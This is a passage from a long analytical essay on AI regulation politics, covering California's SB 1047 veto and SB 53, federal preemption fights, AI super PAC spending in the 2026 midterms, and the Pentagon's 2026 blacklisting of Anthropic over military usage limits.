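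Wiener slightly overstated his case when he said that start-ups weren't covered. A two-year-old company with billions of dollars could train a covered model, and venture firms were funding companies that aimed to do so. For nearly all other start-ups, any harm would have come indirectly, through the models they depend on.

### Liability for open models

Many start-ups can't afford to train their own models, so they build on open ones, which anyone can download and modify. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published by Understanding AI, explains the fear that legal risk would stop companies like Meta from releasing open models.

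Wiener answered that a developer wouldn't have to shut down copies it no longer controlled. The final text confirms this, but it also requires the developer to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer must test for what others might later do to the model, including fine-tuning it or removing its safeguards.

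Suppose a company releases an open model, and criminals cheaply strip out its safeguards and use it for a cyberattack that causes $600 million of damage. The company would be liable only if the attorney general showed that it had failed to take reasonable care, perhaps because it never checked how easily someone could remove the safeguards. If the criminals could have done the same thing with an ordinary search engine, or the model had contributed little, the harm wouldn't count against the company.

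The trade group CCIA (2024) and its allies told Newsom on 6 September that the bill made developers liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs, whatever third parties did. That was an overstatement, but their underlying worry was reasonable. A company that has released an open model can't watch for misuse or cut off a customer, as a company selling access to a closed one can. If no known safeguard survives modification, "reasonable care" might mean not releasing the most dangerous models at all, which someone who fears catastrophe would consider the purpose of the bill.

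The final definition of a derivative was also poorly drafted. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap modifications that worried both sides. A court would have had to work out how this exclusion fitted with the duty to test for such modifications.

### State rules and the threat to leave

OpenAI mainly argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that weapons of mass destruction are a matter for federal experts. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is nearly fair, because OpenAI's letter mentions the safety plans, the board and the attorney general only to say that the federal government should do this work instead.

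SB 1047 gave way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, and it told developers to consider federal guidance. That would have prevented conflicts between California and federal law but not between California and other states, so the objection that state AI laws would create a patchwork of rules still applies to the final text. The objection is less persuasive coming from OpenAI, because its letter raising the objection also invited states to write their own laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring, which could differ from state to state too.

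Wiener agreed that a national law would be better and said he probably wouldn't have proposed SB 1047 if Congress had passed one, according to *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom* (LAist). The federal measures listed in OpenAI's letter were no substitute. They included voluntary company commitments and bills to support a federal AI safety institute, research and education.

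Opponents also predicted that companies would leave California. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that moving headquarters wouldn't help, since the law would apply to every company that did business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz had noted that the bill didn't say this. The final definition of a developer doesn't mention doing business in California either, so the firm could argue that courts would limit the law to work done inside the state. The firm also cited Apple's and Meta's decisions to hold back AI products from Europe because of regulation there. Holding back a product is much easier than giving up California's customers, but companies could have responded to the bill that way.

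### Newsom's veto

The industry and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and he did so on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. It would apply strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, but exempt small, specialised models that could be just as dangerous. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security".

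Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz said SB 1047 would reach too many small companies, whereas Newsom said it ignored small models that might be dangerous. A law that followed his reasoning could have applied to more start-ups than SB 1047.

Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. Opponents got the veto they wanted, but Newsom disputed much of their case, at least in public. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a wish to keep them there may have influenced him more than the details of the thresholds.

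### From SB 53 to the fight over federal preemption

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It omits SB 1047's annual outside audit, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

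Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, without the doubts it had expressed a year earlier. The change in the bill is enough to explain this, since most of what had worried Anthropic in 2024 was gone and the main remaining duty was to publish the kind of plan it already published. OpenAI was still trying to avoid a separate set of duties in California. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had a safety agreement with the federal government or had signed Europe's code of practice.

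New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic then both spoke in its favour while asking for a national law. The signed version gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as in SB 1047. Anthropic accepted this deadline although it had previously called it too short.

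The same comparison applies to two 2026 bills, Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813. A company's support for either bill suggests a change of mind only if the bill contains something the company had earlier rejected.

Opponents of state rules turned to federal preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

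Dario Amodei argued against the ten-year ban in the New York Times in June 2025. He objected to cancelling state laws before anything existed to replace them. He wanted a national law requiring developers to be open about their safety practices, and accepted that it could then replace state laws.

| Actor | Bill or proposal | Position | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 before August amendments | Against | 2 August 2024, letter to Wiener |
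| Y Combinator | SB 1047 before August amendments | Against | By 1 July 2024, letter reported by ITPro |
| Meta | SB 1047 before August amendments | Against | June 2024, letter quoted by Washington Examiner |
| Elon Musk | SB 1047 | For | By 24 September 2024, Los Angeles Times |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 before August amendments | For, if amended | July 2024, recalled in its August letter |
| Anthropic | SB 1047 as amended | Cautiously favourable | 21 August 2024, letter to Newsom |
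| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on enforcing state laws | Against | 5 June 2025, Amodei in the New York Times |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | For | 8 September 2025, company statement |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act as signed | Favourable | December 2025, comments to the press |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 as amended | Against | 21 August 2024, letter to Wiener |
| OpenAI | Relief from state laws for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | For | March 2025, submission to the White House |
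| OpenAI | SB 53 | Wanted federal or European compliance to count | August 2025, letter to Newsom |
| OpenAI | RAISE Act as signed | Favourable | December 2025, comments to the press |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | For | September 2026, company statement |

The venture capital association opposed SB 1047 on 6 August (NVCA 2024), before that month's amendments, and asked Newsom to veto the amended version on 12 September (NVCA 2024). Anthropic, which also wrote before and after the amendments, changed its position. The amendments had evidently dealt with Anthropic's main objection but not with the association's.

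OpenAI's 2026 call for mandatory national rules is consistent with its 2024 letter against SB 1047, which opposed duties under a state law. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license the most capable models. The clearer change came after March 2025, when OpenAI proposed a voluntary arrangement with the federal government. By September 2026 it wanted mandatory rules. It may have become more worried about its models, or it may have concluded that Congress would never override state laws without some binding rules in return.

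The burden such a law would place on OpenAI depends on whether it overrides state laws. For example, a state might require an annual outside audit while a new national law requires only a published safety plan. A developer would have to do both if the national law set a minimum, but would only have to publish the plan if it overrode the state law. In that case, a company that had asked for mandatory rules would have fewer duties than before.

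## Campaign money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, investors and executives who wanted federal preemption launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to elect members of Congress who agreed with them. Within months, people who wanted stricter AI rules set up a rival network, Public First. A donation, unlike a signature, costs the donor money, but it is often hard to tell what the donor wanted in return.

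### How the two networks work

Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that Leading the Future started with about $100 million in commitments and followed the cryptocurrency industry's example. The crypto super PAC Fairshake had raised a huge fund, used it against candidates who wanted regulations the industry disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Fairshake's strategy as the model for the AI networks too.

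Leading the Future's main committee funds two others, Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. The group also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First has a similar structure. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans.

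Working with both parties led to some contradictory advertising. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. A Think Big ad told Utah voters they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement. Another ad, in Texas, praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

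Most of the networks' ads don't mention AI and are about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption, according to *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, a post on an effective altruism forum. Someone who voted for a candidate because of an ad about hospital bills has not expressed an opinion about AI.

### Company gifts and personal gifts

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave it another $25 million. On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, while Dario Amodei and some Anthropic researchers gave their own money to Public First's super PACs. Amodei gave $1 million, about 0.005% of the average Anthropic founder's stake at the November offer price.

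Brockman's gift is evidence of what he wants, but OpenAI's other executives and its shareholders may want something else. Anthropic's gift came from the company, so all its shareholders paid for it. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that Public First Action not spend it on elections.

That restriction may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a nonprofit needs $20 million for staff and research and has raised that much from other donors. If a company gives it another $20 million for staff and research only, the nonprofit can pass the other donors' money to its super PACs. The company can truthfully say that none of its dollars paid for an election ad, although its gift made $20 million of ads possible. Outsiders can't tell how much of this happened at Public First.

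Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

The donors also gave to causes that have little to do with AI. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in the two-year election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans contributed $50 million. Less than half of Andreessen and Horowitz's money went to Leading the Future. Half of the Brockmans' money appears to be the $25 million that Brockman gave in 2025 to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, which Singh (2026) reported in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile*.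 An executive can have many reasons to please a president, including chip exports, government contracts and tariffs, so the gift to MAGA Inc. is much weaker evidence of a donor's views on AI rules than the gift to Leading the Future.

Elon Musk's donations fit his views on AI even less well. He gave $486 million to support Republicans in the cycle, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). Musk had warned about extinction and supported SB 1047, but most of this money helped the party of a president who had dismissed the danger and opposed state AI laws. He may still believe his warnings, but they evidently didn't decide which candidates he funded.

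### Why the published totals disagree

After the election, NDTV Profit reported that Public First had spent more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. Counts based on federal filings are lower. Gage uses a tracker run by the publication Transformer, and UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a count by the broadcaster CNBC. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a third tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which put the two sides' combined spending at $79 million.

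| Where the count appears | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | Each network's total spending on the midterms |
| Gage, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Independent spending on federal races; the second figure includes groups hostile to the AI industry |
| UA.News, to 20 October | About $34 million | About $39 million | Independent spending on federal primaries and general elections |

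Independent spending is money a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. It excludes salaries, polling, nonprofits' issue ads and spending on state elections. For example, a tracker of federal races wouldn't include the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Those ads explain only a small part of the $26 million difference between the two figures for the group. Most of the rest is probably nonprofit advertising and running costs.

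The counts of federal filings also differ. CNBC's figure for Leading the Future is higher than the Transformer tracker's figure from 17 days later, so the two must include different committees or classify some payments differently.

The sums that Leading the Future said it had raised are even less reliable. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as committed, so some of it may never be paid. HR NEWS points out that the network claimed $125 million for 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. If the network spent $54 million and finished with a little over $20 million, those sums account for only about half of the $140 million. The other half could be pledges that donors never paid or nonprofit money that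 no public count includes.

These totals all predate the post-election reports that federal committees had to file by 3 December 2026. Those reports are likely to add more about late donors and running costs than about ads, because super PACs must report ads within a day in the last weeks of a campaign. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on the evening of 3 December, shows that it spent $170.7 million between 15 October and 23 November, more than both AI networks together claimed for the whole cycle. Hindustan Times reports that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave MAGA Inc. $2.5 million in this period.

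### What win rates leave out

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published the figures, with two races still uncalled. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it had picked many candidates in safe seats.

Suppose 40 of the network's 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had a 40% chance. About 41 would win on average even if the network's ads had no effect. Suppose also that Public First chose 17 candidates who each had a 55% chance, so that about nine would win on average. If its money raised each candidate's chance by five percentage points, the average gain would be less than one seat, and nobody could distinguish that from luck.

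The two networks had chosen different kinds of races from the start. In the Texas primaries in March, Leading the Future's affiliate spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, and both won easily enough to avoid a run-off. All three of Public First's candidates in the state went to run-offs. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that Leading the Future was claiming sure winners as its own, while Public First was spending where it might change the result.

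Losses can also mislead. Gage says that Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. One was for a House seat in Montana, where it backed Aaron Flint. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described that district as reliably Republican, so the group probably expected to win. But Democrats gained at least 45 House seats, and Republicans lost in many places where they had expected to win. Public First's results also followed party lines. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, while its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law.

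A donor might still sensibly support a candidate who is certain to win, in order to have access to that person for the next two years. Blocking a law in Congress is also much easier than passing one, so a few grateful members can be useful to an industry that wants fewer rules. But candidates may disagree with their donors even after accepting their help. Donalds, who won in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulation that Leading the Future's funders oppose. McAdams, one of the network's top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and has said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

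The money's most important effect might be on lawmakers whom neither network ever mentioned in an ad. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, as saying that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. If that worked, lawmakers would not introduce bills they otherwise would have. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what similar lawmakers said and sponsored before and after the networks began spending.

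### The Bores primary

Leading the Future made its clearest attempt at intimidation in New York. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the main contest was the June Democratic primary. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 39% to 35%.

The attack ads could have decided the race, since persuading two voters in every hundred to switch from Bores to Lasher would account for the entire margin. But Public First's ads, which cost almost twice as much, may have moved as many voters the other way. It is hard to tell from the early polls how much either side's ads mattered. In March, Public First's poll had Bores in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, behind two other candidates, according to Transformer's *Both sides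 claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. By June, Bores and Lasher had each gained at least 15 points as undecided voters made up their minds.

Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan notes, so Leading the Future kept one candidate out of Congress but did not show that supporting AI rules makes a candidate lose. Lawmakers elsewhere may still have concluded that writing an AI bill can bring $8 million of attack ads, or noticed that it can also bring $15 million of support.

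Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had an obvious reason to describe it favourably, but later events partly support his claim, since the primary mobilised safety advocates and caused trouble inside OpenAI.

### The South Carolina Senate race

In South Carolina, the industry's money supported Darline Graham, a Republican who had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers", according to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

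Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. As the seat began to look vulnerable, Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, put $4.8 million into the race, according to Miller and colleagues. Other counts range from $3.2 million to $4.5 million. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

The donations themselves became an issue in Graham's race, where a group supporting Democrats ran an ad claiming that data centres were bankrolling his campaign. Nothing similar is on record from the New York primary, where Bores's supporters could complain about the industry's money but also had to account for $15 million from the safety side.

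The $4.8 million did not necessarily cause Graham's defeat. Much of it arrived because Graham was already in trouble, so the money and the defeat may have had the same cause. Republicans who had no help from Leading the Future also lost in places their party usually wins. Andrews ran on a wide range of technology issues, including children's safety online and phone-free schools, and little in the campaign record suggests that South Carolinians were voting on whether AI could cause extinction.

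### Donors who pulled back

By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, though it had reported $34 million in cash, according to figures relayed by Bot Mutiny.

Observers who spoke to Sledge thought the networks had realised how much the public disliked AI. That probably influenced Leading the Future, but it can't be the whole explanation, because groups that wanted stricter rules also retreated. According to CNBC, those groups spent 82% of their money on primaries, compared with 76% for Leading the Future. Far fewer people vote in primaries, so each dollar has more effect. In a general election, a network that wants allies in both parties also risks angering one by helping the other win a seat that could decide the majority.

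The mix of candidates receiving money also changed during the year. In June, the three largest beneficiaries of Leading the Future were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. By autumn, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to Financial Express. Many of those Republicans were in safe seats, so the spending could reflect caution as much as party preference.

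In September, Greg Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. NDTV Profit links his decision to "massive pushback" from OpenAI's employees after the Bores race. Employees had already shown in November 2023 that they could overrule a board, and an executive who competes for scarce researchers has good reason to listen to them. Withdrawing required no financial sacrifice, and it is poor evidence that Brockman became more worried about AI or more favourable to state laws. If he had switched sides, he would probably have given money to Public First or publicly supported a bill he had opposed.

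Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democratic funder of Leading the Future, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. He then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats. An investor who expected a Democratic Congress had a practical reason to do this, whatever he thought about AI. Sam Altman also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He was talking about whether the money was effective, so his remark doesn't show that he had given up the aim behind it.

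### Safety advocates and opponents of the industry

Guardrails Alliance, a third kind of group, entered the campaign in June to counter Leading the Future and make the AI industry's money "politically toxic". AI-industry employees, a teachers' union and a professors' association fund it, according to Gage. Another group, Tomorrow Together, has similar aims, and one of its leaders worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

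Gage reports that all 11 of these groups' targets lost. The 11 targets were ten people, because the Ohio senator Jon Husted was on both lists. Nine were Republicans, who may have lost because it was a terrible year for their party. The tenth, Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so his loss is harder to explain that way. Guardrails Alliance spent over $1 million against him, and his defeat is the best evidence that its money had an effect, though many other things could have decided a single race.

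Transformer's tracker lists these groups with Public First as "pro-safety". This made some sense in 2026, since Guardrails Alliance opposed two Republicans whom Leading the Future supported, Flint and Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina. But Public First's supporters think advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for frontier developers, while the hostile groups mainly object to who controls AI and who profits from it. Public First also depends on the kind of money that the hostile groups want to make politically damaging to accept.

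In Sabatier's terms, the two groups share an opponent but not a policy core, so their alliance should be fragile. A law requiring outside tests of frontier models could keep them together, but a ban on new data centres would probably divide them, because Anthropic needs a lot of computing power.

### Data centres or catastrophe

In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. People who fear catastrophe could easily read them as a sign that the public now agrees with them.

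Opposition to data centres explains much of the result at least as well. Voters opposed the centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In a CNBC survey, 63% of registered voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within 10 miles of their homes. Distance matters to someone worried about noise, water or electricity bills, but not to someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. HR NEWS argued before the election that the backlash had more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears, and that voters didn't yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. The exit poll suggests that AI mattered more to voters than that, but its question combined AI with data centres, so the results don't separate opposition to local construction from fear of extinction.

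The strongest evidence on the other side is that, by 52% to 32%, voters in the same CNBC survey wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules. A pause would not affect a data centre that is already running, so these voters were objecting to more than local construction. They could have been thinking of jobs, hacking or chatbots that talk to children, but the Politico poll from September suggests that concern about catastrophe is common enough to be part of the explanation. A pollster could separate the motives by asking the same people whether they would accept a data centre nearby if strict safety laws governed the models inside it.

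Politicians may care less about voters' reasons than about their votes. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, said that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of the voters than of pro-AI spending. But Congress could answer much of the voters' anger by limiting data centres or chatbots for children, without requiring anyone to test a frontier model. By December, with Democrats about to control both chambers, it was still unclear what any federal AI law would contain, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject for their own committees.

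## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, or lose its government business. Anthropic refused, which makes the dispute a good test of whether a company keeps a stated limit when doing so is expensive. Unlike donors, who can choose how much to give and when, Anthropic did not set the cost it faced.

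### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this history and what followed.

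In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, if an agency can lawfully buy records of where people's phones have been, a team of analysts might use them to follow a few hundred people, while an AI system might follow millions.

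Anthropic's limits on military use were narrow. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company also had no technical means of enforcing the terms and couldn't see how the military used Claude. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), a public refusal issued on 26 February, stressed that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he didn't know whether Claude had been used in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have broken the company's limits.

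Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has described the limits as much wider. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description doesn't match the court's account of what Anthropic had offered by February.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

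| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk |
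| 3 March | Hegseth formally makes the designation; Anthropic receives the letter the next day |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in San Francisco and in Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second designation, made under a different law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
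| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security, even though the designation labeled it a danger. The two threats make more sense as attempts to pressure a supplier than as responses to a fear of sabotage.

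Michael's emails support the same conclusion. On 2 March he signed a memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Two days later he thanked Amodei for a quick draft of new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The email also shows that Anthropic was still trying to reach a deal after the government had punished it. An agreement might have weakened the limits, so the episode is better evidence of what Anthropic refused in February than of the minimum it would have accepted.

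### What the designation does

Congress created the power in 2010 because it worried that an adversary might sabotage the military's computer systems through its suppliers. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a company from supplying certain sensitive systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, directly or as a subcontractor. He must first find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available. The law doesn't let him stop a company from supplying other agencies, or tell contractors whom to deal with in their other business.

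Hegseth went much further than the designation itself when he announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. If an aircraft maker used Claude both to write missile software for the Pentagon and to run its payroll, the designation would stop only the missile work, but Hegseth's version would have stopped both. It would also have stopped military contractors from selling to Anthropic. That could have put Anthropic out of business, because Amazon and Google do business with the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power.

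*A statement from Dario Amodei* told customers in March that the letter applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He was probably right, but contractors might still drop Claude altogether to avoid having to prove where they had used it. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned in November that federal contractors who relied on Anthropic risked breaching their contracts and having their services disrupted.

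### Two courts, two answers

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic won four of its five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Lin also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it, and the Pentagon tests each new one before use. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but objected to the sweeping penalties.

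The appeals court in Washington was considering a separate designation under a 2018 law on federal purchasing. Two of its three judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design future models to refuse tasks the military considered permitted. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover a contractor that was open about the restrictions it enforced.

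Both decisions can stand because they apply different laws, so Anthropic is free of the government-wide ban but still barred from Pentagon work. As of late November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the government's argument that the case raises no legal question important enough for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

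The Pentagon did not wait for the courts, and by September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Rivals that took the work

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. It had already added Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its new AI platform. Anthropic's refusal could therefore keep Claude out of certain uses, but the Pentagon could probably use another company's model instead.

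OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". Altman admitted a few days later that the timing "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In July OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

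These limits sound almost identical to Anthropic's, but they may not go beyond existing law. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government purchasing at George Washington University, wrote in March that the published excerpt of the contract gave OpenAI no separate right to forbid lawful uses. If that is still true, OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic rejected. If the limits do go beyond the law, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had punished Anthropic for requesting, which would strengthen Lin's finding of retaliation.

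Elon Musk's companies did business with both the Pentagon and Anthropic. In February, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". In May, his company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, began selling Anthropic computing power under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Hegseth's original ban would have forbidden the deal because SpaceX is a major military contractor. Either side can cancel in 2027 with 90 days' notice, but the sale shows that the government's hostility did little to deter SpaceX.

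### Public backing and private pressure

Many outside groups and individuals supported Anthropic in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, former military leaders, civil liberties groups, the libertarian Cato Institute and Catholic theologians. The only outside brief for the government before the September ruling came from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump.

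The OpenAI and Google employees wrote in a personal capacity. They took some risk, because they were helping a competitor while their own employers sold AI to the Pentagon. They chose to sign, so their brief doesn't show how widely their colleagues at either company shared their views.

Four technology trade groups also supported Anthropic. One of them, CCIA, had urged Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, a bill that Anthropic cautiously favoured. CCIA had not become more worried about catastrophe, but its members also sell to the government and have an interest in being able to refuse a contract term without being blacklisted.

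A group of investors, including the Nathan Cummings Foundation, John O'Farrell and several firms that invest with social aims, also filed a brief. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, filed nothing under their own names in the Washington case. Both had Pentagon business to protect and gained from Anthropic's growth, so it made commercial sense to stay out of the case and keep working with the company, whatever they thought of the two limits.

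At least one investor withdrew. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars as the dispute grew in February. This put little financial pressure on Anthropic, which raised $30 billion that month.

Public briefs don't show whether large shareholders privately urged Amodei to settle. His refusal was harder than it looked if they did, and easier if they encouraged him or kept quiet. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is a reason not to treat public silence as neutrality, because investors with no votes worked hard behind the scenes to bring Altman back.

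### The summer's export controls

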